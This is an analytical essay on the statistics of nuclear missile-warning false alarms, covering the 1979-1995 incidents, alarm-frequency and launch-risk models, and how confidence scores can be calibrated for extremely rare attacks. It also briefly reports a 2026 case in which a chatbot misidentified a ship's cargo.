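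Recalibrating the scores to match observed frequencies would not separate attacks from non-attacks any better. In *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, a study of tools that predict whether defendants will commit violence before trial, Pollanen (2026) proves that any adjustment that keeps cases in the same order leaves the likelihood ratio at every corresponding threshold unchanged. If an alarm is probably false, recalibration can make its stated probability more accurate, but it can't make the alarm more likely to be real. Pollanen estimates that the tools have likelihood ratios of about 2 to 6. At a base rate of 3%, they would need a ratio of 32 for half of their "high risk" labels to be right.

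### What happens in the far tail

All of these d′ calculations assume normal distributions of equal width. This assumption can work well at ordinary thresholds. For the best system in the gullet contest, it predicts that 3.6% of alarms would be right at the realistic ratio, and the measured figure was 3.5%. But that system flagged about a quarter of the harmless images, so the result tests the assumption only in the middle of the distribution, while the reference case depends on the tail, 4.55 standard deviations from the mean.

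Attack scores might be more spread out than the model assumes. In *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019) told 31 professional airport screeners to flag bags more readily. The measured d′ fell, although it should not depend on the threshold. In a second experiment, 124 screeners rated their confidence, and the results implied that scores for bags with prohibited items were about twice as spread out as scores for harmless bags. Earlier studies had implied a ratio of about 1.7. A likely reason is that some prohibited items are much harder to spot than others.

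Attacks may vary in the same way. If their scores were 1.7 to 2 times as spread out as non-attack scores, the averages would have to be 8.4 to 9.2 non-attack standard deviations apart to catch 99% of attacks, instead of 6.9. But the wider spread would help a weaker detector. At the reference case's false-positive rate, a detector with an AUC of 0.99 would catch about half of all attacks if the spread ratio were 1.7, compared with 10% if the spreads were equal.

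The tail of the non-attack scores matters even more, because it determines the false-positive rate. *A Transfer of Technology from Engineering* explains that much of the noise in a radio receiver comes from the random motion of electrons. Engineers can work out from physics how often this noise will reach a given level. A missile warning system also has to deal with sunlight on clouds, failing components, unfamiliar rockets and human mistakes. No physical law makes these follow a bell curve, and they are the events most likely to produce extreme scores.

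Suppose the designers set the threshold at 4.55, assuming that every attack-free day follows the normal curve, but a few do not. The table shows the effect for a system with a d′ of 6.9.

| Attack-free days | Time between false alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| All follow the normal curve | 1,000 years | 50% |
| On 1 day in 1,000, scores are twice as spread out | 190 years | 16% |
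| On 1 day in 1,000, scores are three times as spread out | 41 years | 4% |
| On 1 day in 10,000, something looks exactly like an attack | 27 years | 2.6% |

Doubling the spread on one day in 1,000 would increase the overall standard deviation by only about 0.15% and hardly change the AUC, but it would make false alarms about five times as frequent. The designers could restore the original rate by raising the threshold to about 5.6, but d′ would then have to be 7.9 to keep the 99% hit rate. They would also have to know about the heavier tail, and they would have almost no data in that tail, because in 40 years of daily scores from a normal distribution, only about one would exceed 3.8 standard deviations.

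The last row is worse because no threshold can fix it. Suppose something indistinguishable from an attack, such as a realistic exercise fed into the live system, appears on one day in 10,000. Raising the threshold then removes real alarms at the same rate as false ones. The likelihood ratio cannot exceed 10,000, so the probability of attack cannot exceed about 2.7%, however sophisticated the model. Only a different kind of evidence that distinguishes the two could raise that probability further.

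### Are missiles easier to recognise than tumours?

A missile's plume is very hot, burns for minutes and follows a path largely determined by physics, whereas an early tumour may be a faint shadow. The separation between a launch and no launch could therefore be much greater than in medical imaging, especially after a sensor has followed the object for a minute or two. Engineers can also measure performance on thousands of real launches. However, the Space Force's figure of 1,200 false tracks for every real event suggests that the separation is modest when a track first appears, though crews evidently resolve most of the doubtful ones.

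The objection is much weaker when the question is whether a launch is part of an attack, because a missile has the same plume on a test flight as in an attack. The two differ in where the missile is going, how many others are in the air and why someone launched it. In the March 1980 episode, officers took five minutes to establish the destination. Airport screening has a similar split between easy and hard targets. Guns and knives have well-defined shapes that software can recognise, according to *A Benchmark Dataset for Concealed Improvised Explosive Device Detection*, but home-made bombs vary widely and can closely resemble the laptops and phones in which people hide them.

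How well a detector separates attack from non-attack also depends on the size of the attack. Hundreds of missiles heading for North America would look nothing like a test, so a detector might distinguish a massive attack from real non-attack events very well. Its false alarms would then come mainly from faults and mistakes within the warning system. But a single missile from a submarine could look like a test for several minutes. A system could therefore meet the requirement easily for a massive attack and fail it badly for a small one, and a single d′ or AUC covering both would hide the difference.

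## False alarms on record and what caused them

The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 are unusually well documented. They show what kind of input got past the ordinary checks, and the counts NORAD released for those years can be roughly compared with the reference case.

### Two faults inside the computers

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD showed a mass Soviet missile attack that was actually a simulation. Staff were using it to test NORAD's computers, and nobody could explain how it reached the live warning display. After a four-month investigation, NORAD's commander admitted in a letter, now in the National Security Archive's collection, that his staff could not reproduce the failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, which the Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls a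 distortion.

The simulation was convincing at first because its designers had meant it to look like an attack. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles approaching, but the radars were working normally and had detected none, and the satellites had detected no launches. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained this to President Carter in a memorandum filed under *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). Officers at the Pentagon's command centre and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, received some sensor data directly and noticed the mismatch within a minute.

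Brown wrote that it took less than six minutes to rule out an attack, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight. Meanwhile, ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. IPS's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) reports that bombers and missiles went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been involved and no nuclear unit had raised its alert level. Brown wrote within days of the event, though he also had reason to be reassuring.

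The false alarms of mid-1980 came from a cheap computer chip that failed, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980). NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message so they could check that the line was working. The message had the same format as an attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. When the chip failed, it began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random.

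The U.S. Defense Department's *False Missile Alert* (1980), sent by Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, gives the timings of two false alarms. On 28 May, a screen at Strategic Air Command showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. Early on 3 June, the same screen showed two missiles and then 200, and in less than two minutes the command had ordered bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. Twelve minutes after the first false display that morning, the Pentagon's screens began to show missiles too, and shortly afterwards they showed 220 as having already landed.

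Officers suspected an error from the start because no sensor had detected anything, the numbers did not fit any pattern a real attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. Even so, 32 minutes passed before the emergency conference ended. The false data entered the messages as they left NORAD, so it never appeared on NORAD's own screens, and NORAD could not see what it was sending.

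After this alarm, NORAD installed a program to detect any repeat of the error. On 6 June, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false missile warnings returned. The new program did not immediately identify the error, so the bomber crews started their engines again, and the alert lasted 17 minutes.

A well-known story about Brzezinski may be about the June alarm rather than the November one. In Robert Gates's memoir, Brzezinski gets a call at three in the morning in November 1979 and learns that 2,200 missiles are on their way. But the 3 June alarm began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington, and the faulty chip produced numbers like 2,200. In November the screens showed 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive.

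### Debris, sunlight and a research rocket

Other alarms began with something a sensor had really detected. At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon indicated that a submarine had launched a missile that would land in the sea off the coast. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski how it felt to hear NORAD repeat "we have high confidence in the system" with four or five minutes left. The duty officer should technically have called a higher-level conference with Brzezinski and the defense secretary, but he held back because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

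Two days later, Odom reported in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* that the cause was still unknown. A falling Soviet space object looked less and less likely to be the cause, and the software was supposed to distinguish such objects from missiles. Hart and Goldwater nevertheless attributed the alarm to a rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit.

Odom also mentioned a "high confidence" report from another radar a few weeks earlier. That report was accurate in that the radar was tracking a real object, but the object was space debris. Confidence that a radar has a good track is different from confidence that the object is a missile, and both are different from confidence that an attack is under way.

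Details of the two best-known Soviet and Russian alarms are less certain because they come largely from participants' later accounts. On 26 September 1983, a newly installed Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched several Minuteman missiles, according to UPI (2019). Accounts usually put the number at five. The accepted explanation is that sunlight reflected from high clouds reached the satellite at an angle that made it look like rocket plumes.

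Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm to be false and did not report it as an attack. He doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with so few missiles, and he distrusted the new warning system. By his own account, he could not be sure for about 23 minutes. It was sensible to expect a massive attack, but that reasoning would have led him to dismiss a real attack if it had been small.

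On 25 January 1995 a Russian radar detected a large rocket rising from the Norwegian coast. It carried instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crew. The rocket looked like a possible American Trident missile fired from a submarine. The warning reached President Yeltsin, whose nuclear briefcase was activated, and within minutes the rocket's track showed that it was no threat to Russia.

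Barrett and colleagues' *Appendix and Supplement* rates the 1983 alarm as roughly equivalent to a Threat Assessment Conference on the American scale, and the 1995 alarm as roughly equivalent to a Missile Attack Conference, the level that involves the president.

### Why better missile recognition would not have helped

A simulation, a broken chip, a falling rocket body, an unlucky angle of sunlight and a lost message caused these alarms. None came from unusually strong but otherwise ordinary sensor noise. In a similar case in October 1960, before these alarms, a radar in Greenland reported dozens of missiles after the Moon rose over Norway, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*.

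Designers had not planned for most of these inputs. The Mount Hebo alarm is an exception, because they had foreseen falling debris and written software to reject it. Sunlight was also a known problem for infrared satellites, but the designers evidently had not prepared for that particular alignment.

Software that recognised missiles more accurately would have made little difference to several of the alarms. In June 1980 the error arose after the computers had analysed the sensor data, so it would have corrupted even a perfect classifier's output. In November 1979 a classifier given the simulated data would have correctly found that they resembled an attack, and a better one might have assigned a higher confidence score. In 1995 there was a real rocket, but the crew had not received the notice from Norway.

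Tests on archived sensor data would miss many of the causes of serious false alarms, such as mislabelled simulations and faulty outgoing messages. A developer could measure a tiny false-positive rate on millions of past tracks that include neither. That rate would be correct for the classifier but much too low for the warning system as a whole.

### How often alarms occurred

A Missile Display Conference is the first step American crews take in evaluating sensor data. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine conferences in 1979 and the first half of 1980, or about seven a day. Crews held these when, for example, a satellite had changed position or detected a source of heat other than a missile. Another 147 conferences dealt with possible threats to North America.

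Barrett and colleagues report annual counts of that second kind of 43, 70, 78, 149, 186, 218 and 255 for 1977 to 1983. The two senators' figures fit that order, which suggests that the number rose every year. Published counts of Threat Assessment Conferences are either zero or two a year and total six.

The next table compares these totals with the reference case, assuming that 99% of attacks would lead to each level of conference.

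| Level of alarm | US total, 1977–83 | Average time between alarms | Share that would be real in the reference case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile Display Conference on a possible threat | 999 | 2.6 days | 0.0007% |
| Threat Assessment Conference | 6 | 14 months | 0.1% |
| Missile Attack Conference | 0 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Required for half of alarms to be real | – | 1,000 years | 50% |

Threat Assessment Conferences were over 850 times as frequent as the reference case allows. Their purpose was to bring in senior officers and take precautions, which is worth doing even when an attack is unlikely, so this frequency does not make them a failure. But for half of the alarms that reach the president to be real, no more than about one in 860 of these conferences could wrongly go on to that level.

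The published counts are probably too low. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, described a seven-minute Threat Assessment Conference in June 1978 as the third of the year. A computer mistake at a radar station had caused it. NORAD told the Senate inquiry that its own equipment might produce false data two or three times a year, but it had kept no records of such incidents before June 1980. It has released no false alarm rates since the mid-1980s.

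The 1995 alarm allows a very rough estimate of the false-alarm rate at the highest level. Barrett and colleagues assume that both countries have used their present procedures since about 1975, which gives 74 years of combined operation by 2012. If there was only one false alarm in that time, with none kept secret, about 7% of alarms at that level would be real in the reference case. But with only one event, the true average interval between false alarms could plausibly be from 13 years to almost 3,000, so the system could meet the requirement or fall far short of it.

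### From alarm counts to the risk of war

In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) used the American counts to model the risk in a long crisis in which each superpower was prepared to launch on warning, before any warhead had landed. They concluded that a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack had about a 50% chance of occurring during such a crisis. They did not estimate how often such crises happen, and a leader might not order an attack even after such an alarm.

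The danger in this kind of model comes from alarms that last longer than the time available for a decision. Barrett and colleagues assume that the time needed to resolve an alarm follows an exponential distribution, which makes long alarms increasingly rare. The chance that an alarm is still unresolved when time runs out is then

e^(−decision time ÷ average time to resolve an alarm)

One estimate puts the most likely average time to resolve an alarm at 3.5 minutes. If the United States were prepared to act on one type of sensor, it would most likely have about 20 minutes to decide in an attack by land-based missiles and just over three minutes in an attack by submarines. At the average rate for 1977–83, a 30-day crisis would include about 12 alarms. The chance that at least one of them would take longer to resolve than the time available is about 4% with 20 minutes to decide and about 99%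 with three. This chance depends far more on the time available than on the number of false alarms.

The record also gives reason to doubt the assumption that alarm durations are exponentially distributed, which Barrett and colleagues say still needs checking against data. If it held and alarms lasted 3.5 minutes on average, about one in 9,000 would last at least 32 minutes, as the one on 3 June 1980 did. At the average alarm rate, that would happen about once in 65 years. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because officers had concluded that the data were false well before the conference ended. The models also treat alarms as independent, but one faulty component produced three in ten days.

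Barrett and colleagues also had to estimate two probabilities that nobody has been able to observe directly: the chance that a Threat Assessment Conference leads to a Missile Attack Conference, and the chance that a leader then launches. For both, they used the method that gave a risk of 1 in 79 after 77 years without an attack. If something has not happened on any of the *n* occasions when it could have, the average estimate of its probability is 1 ÷ (*n* + 2).

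The estimate for a leader's decision in calm times is based on one occasion, the Norwegian rocket, and gives an average launch probability of one in three. The estimate for a decision during a crisis is based on no occasions and gives one in two. Many readers will find both figures too high, and both are based on almost no evidence about leaders.

By the same formula, a clean record lowers the estimated risk slowly. At the published rate, one country would have held about 32 Threat Assessment Conferences in 37 years. If none had gone further, the average estimate of the chance that the next one would do so would be one in 34. Lowering that estimate to the one in 860 that the reference case allows would take about 1,000 years of conferences that went no further. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that the model gives each alarm a higher chance of going wrong when a system has fewer false alarms,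 because there are fewer safe outcomes on record.

About half of the estimated risk of a mistaken launch comes from calm periods. If leaders would never believe a warning outside a crisis, the median risk falls from 0.9% a year to 0.3%. Both estimates assume that Russia's system behaves like the American one and that alarm rates have not changed much since 1983. No public data is available to check either assumption.

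### A chatbot and a Chinese ship

None of the alarms in those counts came from modern AI. The closest public case is from intelligence analysis, not missile warning. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, a CNN story by Lillis and Cohen (2026), describes an intelligence report that circulated in the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. The report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship but cancelled the operation when officials found that an analyst had used an AI chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo.

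CNN relied on four anonymous sources, one of whom said the report "almost started a war", according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN did not specify what the ship was really carrying, and US Central Command, which commands American forces in the region, did not immediately comment. The story is plausible, but outsiders can't check how close the ships came to a confrontation.

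Very few ships carry parts for nuclear weapons, so even if a chatbot seldom misread a cargo, most of its reports of such parts could be wrong. The error was also harder to detect than the one in June 1980, when officers could check the false numbers against the sensor indicators and see that nothing had registered. An officer who receives a written intelligence report may have no way of knowing that its main claim came from a chatbot.

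### Does catching every alarm mean the system works?

People in the chain stopped all of these alarms before anyone used a weapon, and some observers consider that the most important fact about them. Hart and Goldwater wrote that in June 1980 "the total system worked properly", because people correctly evaluated the faulty electronics' output. Brown had reached much the same conclusion about November 1979. An opinion piece in Warrior Maven cites the senators' report to argue that claims of a near miss are greatly exaggerated.

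In 1979 and 1980, officers doubted the computer-generated attack warnings within minutes, and no Missile Attack Conference took place. Strategic Air Command deliberately started bombers' engines when data were ambiguous, because bombers on the ground would have had only minutes to escape a real attack. This precaution was easy to reverse.

But the conditions were favourable. Tension between the superpowers was low enough in November 1979 for officers to be sceptical from the start, and the radars showed no attack, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* points out. *The Limits of Safety*, by the political scientist Scott Sagan, argues that the outcome could have been worse during a serious political dispute or a Soviet missile test, when the sensors would have shown real launches alongside the false ones. According to the National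 Security Archive's summary of his argument, Sagan also complained that officials blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape when the design of the command system was at fault.

A more basic problem is that every alarm so far has been false, so a crew that dismissed them all without looking would have the same record as a crew with excellent judgement. The catches are evidence that people in the chain can reject false warnings, but not that they would accept a true one in time. Hart and Goldwater saw part of this problem. They noticed "an air of confusion" after officers had decided that the data were wrong, and asked whether the same officers could have dealt with a real attack that began during the confusion.

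The Mount Hebo alarm is hard to score. The duty officer was right not to call the higher conference, but he departed from procedure by not calling it. If the missile had been real, the same decision would have used up most of the time that Brzezinski and the defense secretary had to respond.

The record of false alarms is most useful for judging repairs. NORAD launched fighters in response to the November 1979 false alarm but not in June 1980. After June it changed the format of its test message and added a display of what it was sending, and under most conditions Strategic Air Command's duty officer had to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews. NORAD also built a separate site for testing software, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. These changes make the same faults less likely to cause another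 alarm, but they offer less protection against a new kind of fault, which Brown warned Carter in 1980 to expect.

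## What a calibrated confidence score means when events are rare

NORAD's false displays in 1979 and 1980 showed numbers of missiles but not the probability that the missiles existed. The alerts the Defense Innovation Unit wants would include a confidence score, which an officer would naturally read as the probability that the alert is correct. That is safe only if the score is calibrated. However, a model can get an excellent result on the most common measure of calibration even when nearly all its alarms are false.

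### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

Suppose a model gives each case a probability *p* of being an attack. The model is calibrated if, for every value of *p* it uses,

share of real attacks among the cases given probability p = p

Calibration is a property of groups of cases, as Lane (2025) explains in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*. A single case either is an attack or isn't, so one outcome can't show that a score of 70% was right.

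Accuracy is the share of yes-or-no answers that are correct, and discrimination is how well the scores separate attacks from non-attacks. When events are rare, forecasts can be highly accurate without discriminating at all. For example, in 1884 J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of 2,803 tornado forecasts, 96.6% of which were correct. G. K. Gilbert then pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been correct 98.2% of the time, as Murphy (1996) recounts in *The Finley Affair*.

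Finley's forecasts contained information. A tornado followed 28 of his 100 "tornado" forecasts and only 23 (0.85%) of his 2,703 "no tornado" forecasts. Reading "tornado" as a 28% chance would have given a calibrated and useful forecast instead of a badly misleading certainty.

A forecast can also be calibrated but useless. *JUCAL* (2026), which proposes a calibration method, notes that a classifier can achieve a perfect calibration score by ignoring its inputs and giving every case the same overall frequency. In the reference case, a system that reported a 2.7-in-a-million chance of attack every day would be perfectly calibrated, but it would report the same number on the day of an attack. Conversely, a model that gave every attack 51% and everything else 49% would have perfect discrimination (an AUC of 1) but very poor calibration.

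Scores can also look calibrated when errors in different groups of cases cancel out. In the earlier example, where attacks came only during crises, fewer than 3% of all alarms were real, but about 96% of alarms during crises were real and none in calm periods were. If that system gave every alarm a probability of 2.6%, its scores would be calibrated on average but far too low in crises and slightly too high in calm periods. Lane describes a chart that reveals this problem by splitting the cases at each confidence level into groups, but it requires data on the cases as well as their scores.

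### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score, which began in weather forecasting, is the average squared error of a set of probabilities:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a perfect score is 0. Allan Murphy, who later wrote the history of the Finley dispute, showed in 1973 that the score splits into three parts:

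Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- reliability = average of (stated probability − observed frequency at that probability)²
- resolution = average of (observed frequency at that probability − base rate)²
- uncertainty = base rate × (1 − base rate)

Reliability measures calibration, and despite its name a lower value is better. Resolution is higher when forecasts sort cases into groups where the event occurs at different rates. Uncertainty depends only on how common the event is, so the forecaster can't change it.

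Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a simple way to calculate the first two parts, reliability and resolution. Reliability is how much the Brier score falls when each stated probability is replaced with how often the event occurred when the forecaster gave that probability. Resolution is how much lower this recalibrated score is than the score for always forecasting the base rate.

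Finley's results make a good worked example if "tornado" counts as 100% and "no tornado" as 0%. The uncertainty is 0.0179 in every row.

| Forecast | Probability for "tornado" | Probability for "no tornado" | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finley's, read as certainties | 100% | 0% | 0.0186 | 0.0025 | 0.0339 |
| Finley's, recalibrated | 28% | 0.85% | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0153 |
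| Always the base rate | 1.8% | 1.8% | 0 | 0 | 0.0179 |
| Always "no tornado" | 0% | 0% | 0.0003 | 0 | 0.0182 |

Read as certainties, Finley's forecasts score worse than never forecasting a tornado. Recalibrated, they have the best score in the table, although their resolution is the same as before. (The improvement is slightly flattering, because the calculation uses the same forecasts to find the frequencies and to test them.)

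### How the usual measure hides bad alarms

Machine-learning researchers more often report the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort cases into bins by stated probability, find the gap between the average stated probability and the observed frequency in each bin, and average the gaps:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of cases in the bin × |observed frequency − average stated probability|)

Weighting each bin by its number of cases keeps a few odd cases from dominating the result. When events are rare, those few cases are the alarms, so the weighting also gives the alarms little influence on the result.

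Suppose a model scores a million cases and gives 1,000 of them a 90% probability of attack, but only 10 of the 1,000 are real. All its other scores are perfectly calibrated. The ECE is then

1,000 ÷ 1,000,000 × |1% − 90%| = 0.00089

Every alarm overstates the probability of attack by 90 times, yet the ECE is only 0.00089. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, measured an average ECE of 0.052 for two common kinds of model on five public datasets, so a model with this score would look outstanding.

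In the reference case, which is more extreme, a system raises one false alarm every 27 years, and fewer than 3% of its alarms are real. If it gave each alarm a 99% probability of being real and was calibrated on all other days, its expected calibration error (ECE) would be about 0.0001.

Some developers measure confidence in whichever answer the model gives, instead of the probability of attack. This makes the problem worse, because nearly every case is then a confident and correct "no attack". *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026), a comparison of recalibration methods, warns that calibration measures can mislead in this way when one class is far more common. It also notes that the ECE depends strongly on the number of bins. With ten equal bins, a common choice, every score from 90% to 100% falls in the same bin, although the difference between 99% and 99.9997% can matter a lot for rare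 events.

One alternative is the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin. In the million-case example it would be 0.89, which makes the miscalibration obvious. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the subject, suggests this measure for applications where large errors are unacceptable. *Socrates Loss* (2026), which proposes a training method, leaves it out because rare events and nearly empty bins can distort it. For example, if a bin contains a single alarm with a score of 60% and the alarm is false, the gap is 0.6 even if the model is perfectly calibrated.

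The Brier score does better if the system is compared with a forecast that always gives the base rate. Over 100,000 years, a reference-case system that met the standard for half of its alarms to be real would raise 99 real alarms and 99 false ones, and miss one attack. If it gave each alarm 50% and every other day zero, its squared errors would add up to about 50. If it gave each alarm 99%, they would add up to about 98, so overconfidence would remove nearly all of its advantage over always giving the base rate, which totals 100. But averaged over 36.5 million days, the two Brier scores are 0.0000014 and 0.0000027, and most published tables would round both to zero. The calculation also requires a record that contains attacks.

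### Training on more attacks than occur

A common cause of inflated scores is training data with too many positive cases. Developers often rebalance their data because an algorithm trained on one positive case among thousands can reach high accuracy in training by labeling every case negative. For nuclear attack, they have to set the balance themselves, because they have to simulate every attack in the training set.

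A model trained on half attacks and half non-attacks learns a base rate of 50%. Using it where attacks are much rarer is a prior shift, the kind of distribution shift in which only the base rate changes. Bayes' theorem gives the correction. The odds that a well-calibrated model gives in training are the training odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the evidence, and the true odds in use are the real prior odds multiplied by the same ratio. Therefore

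corrected odds = stated odds × (real prior odds ÷ training prior odds)

With balanced training data, the training odds are 1 to 1, so the stated odds are the likelihood ratio. A score of 99% means odds of 99 to 1. In the reference case, the real prior odds are 1 to 365,000, so the corrected odds are 99 to 365,000, or about 1 in 3,700.

| Score from a model trained on balanced data | Probability of attack in the reference case |
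|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00027% |
| 99% | 0.027% |
| 99.99% | 2.7% |
| 99.99973% | 50% |
| 99.99997% | 90% |
| 99.999997% | 99% |

The probability of an attack reaches 50% only when the model's score is about 0.9999973. At a score of 0.99, only about 0.01 lower, the true probability is 1 in 3,700. An ECE of 0.01 on balanced test data would usually count as very good, but an error of that size at the top of the scale could make a remote possibility look like an even chance. A display that rounded to whole percentages would show the two scores as 99% and 100%.

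The correction is exact only if the model was well calibrated in training and attacks and non-attacks look the same in use as they did in the training data. *Odds-Shift Slippage in One-vs-Rest Rankers* (2026) tested the related practice of giving rare cases extra weight. In simulated data, the formula exactly reversed the effect of the weighting for a model able to represent the true relationship. It failed for LightGBM, a popular program that builds models from decision trees, where parts of the model had saturated, and scores near 100% matter most for warning of rare attacks.

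Several studies have measured how much rebalancing distorts scores. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, a study of a standard method for predicting medical risks, found that rebalancing did not improve AUC and made the models strongly overestimate the probability of the rare outcome. The overestimate was larger when the outcome was rarer.

Liu found something similar in tree-based models. In a dataset with 70 negative cases for every positive one, discarding negatives until the classes were equal raised the ECE from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to the small training set that remained, about 50 cases, because another random sample of that size gave almost the same error. But that sample was also balanced, so either the lack of data or the wrong base rate could have caused the error. The wrong base rate alone could produce an error this large,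 since a model that learned only that half of its training cases were positive would give every case 50%, for an ECE of 0.486.

In Liu's tests, giving the rare class more weight without changing the data did much less harm, raising the average ECE from 0.052 to 0.058. But four of the five datasets had only two or three negatives per positive, so the results are weak evidence about very rare events.

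### Repairing the scores

The usual correction is recalibration, which fits a curve from the model's scores to the frequencies observed in data held back from training. In Liu's tests, it worked well for models trained with SMOTE, a method that invents extra positive cases by interpolating between real ones. Their average ECE fell from 0.061 to 0.021, lower than that of models trained on the original data. The prior-shift formula did not correct these models, because the invented cases had changed what positives looked like as well as how many there were. A warning model would have this problem in an extreme form, since all of its examples of attacks would be invented.

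Recalibration could not always undo the damage from rebalancing in simulations cited by *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of research on SMOTE.

Recalibration also needs positive cases. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) recalibrates its models only when the held-back data contain at least ten events. In the reference case, collecting ten attacks would take about 10,000 years. With fewer events, recalibration can make a model worse. In one *Odds-Shift Slippage* dataset, which had a median of five positive cases per category for calibration, a flexible method lowered the models' ranking score from 0.593 to 0.549.

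With thousands of events, developers can compare different ways of producing probabilities. Yi and Seo (2026), in *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions*, built a warning system from 2,427 cases of ice forming at weather stations on South Korean expressways. Every half hour, their model estimated the chance that ice would form within three hours, which happened after 0.9% of the estimates. They trained three versions to compare the probabilities: one without extra weight on icing, one with it, and one without it but with recalibration. The paper doesn't report the results of this comparison, so it doesn't show which approach is best. Its main results come from the unweighted version without recalibration.

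The icing model also had a good AUC (0.885) but many false alarms. Its Brier score was only 4.1% better than that of a forecast that always gave the base rate. When Yi and Seo set the threshold to catch 80% of icing events, each station had about four false alarms a day, or one for every 12 checks without icing.

They also applied the model, without retraining, to 127 other stations where icing was more common, occurring at 1.4% of checks. If only the frequency of icing had changed, the prior-shift formula would multiply the odds by about 1.6 and turn a 10% forecast into 15%. This correction is modest, and researchers could check it against the new stations' records. For a model trained on balanced data, the reference case requires dividing the odds by 365,000, and there are no attacks on record to check the result against.

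### Tail calibration

A forecast's average calibration over all cases is little guide to its calibration on rare ones, so *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) introduced a separate standard for extremes. The paper showed that a forecast can meet the ordinary standard without meeting this one.

The theory concerns forecasts of a quantity, such as tomorrow's wind speed, that give a probability for every possible value. Such a forecast is calibrated in the ordinary sense if outcomes fall below its 10th percentile 10% of the time, below its 20th percentile 20% of the time, and so on. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, define tail calibration above a threshold *t*, such as gale force, by two conditions:

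- Occurrence: the outcome exceeds *t* as often as the forecasts predict on average.
- Severity: when the outcome does exceed *t*, it falls evenly across the percentiles of the range predicted above *t*.

Overall calibration and tail calibration do not imply each other. Wessel and colleagues tested three types of model on British wind speeds, from simple formulas to generative neural networks. None was tail calibrated for extreme winds, not even the more flexible models. Penalising errors in the tail during training improved tail calibration, but made the forecasts less well calibrated overall.

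Only occurrence applies to the question of whether an attack is under way, because the answer is yes or no. If a system predicted the number of incoming warheads, severity would matter as well. The occurrence condition above is weak, since a forecast that always gives the base rate satisfies it. *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold* (Shahroudi and Kull, 2026) also gives a stronger version, which requires that events occur 20% of the time when the forecast is 20%, and likewise for every other probability. This is the definition of calibration from the start of this section, applied to crossing the threshold.

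The right way to check calibration is to select cases by their scores, because selecting them by outcome gives misleading results. A perfectly calibrated score of 50% looks too low if we select only days with attacks, and too high if we select only attack-free days. The record of nuclear warning contains only attack-free days, so any score above zero looks too high, whether or not it was.

Shahroudi and Kull's method, published in November 2026, corrects a finished model at a threshold chosen in advance, such as the wind speed at which a weather service issues a warning. It makes two corrections, using data held back from training. The first adjusts the probability *p* of crossing the threshold with a curve that has three adjustable numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*:

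log of corrected odds = c + a × log(p) − b × log(1 − p)

If *a* and *b* are 1 and *c* is 0, the probability stays the same. The second correction adjusts the predicted severity, using only the cases that crossed the threshold. The method does not change the relative probabilities of values below the threshold. In tests on eight public datasets, it improved overall calibration at the threshold compared with both the original forecasts and a correction applied to the whole range, but it did somewhat worse on other measures of forecast quality.

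This method is promising for weather, where a service may have hundreds of past storms. It could also suit the launch question, since missile warning crews track thousands of real launches. For the attack question, there are no past events to recalibrate on. The second correction requires at least one event, and Shahroudi and Kull caution that their guarantee may be uninformative when events are few. With no events, the best-fitting version of the first correction would push every probability towards zero, so a model recalibrated on the historical record would treat every future warning as false.

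### Is good ranking enough?

An alarm may not need calibrated scores, only scores that rank attacks above non-attacks and a threshold in the right place. If the right threshold is 0.9999973, engineers can use it whether or not that number is a true probability. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* supports this view. It concludes that moving the threshold achieves the same balance between hits and false alarms as rebalancing the data, without distorting the probabilities.

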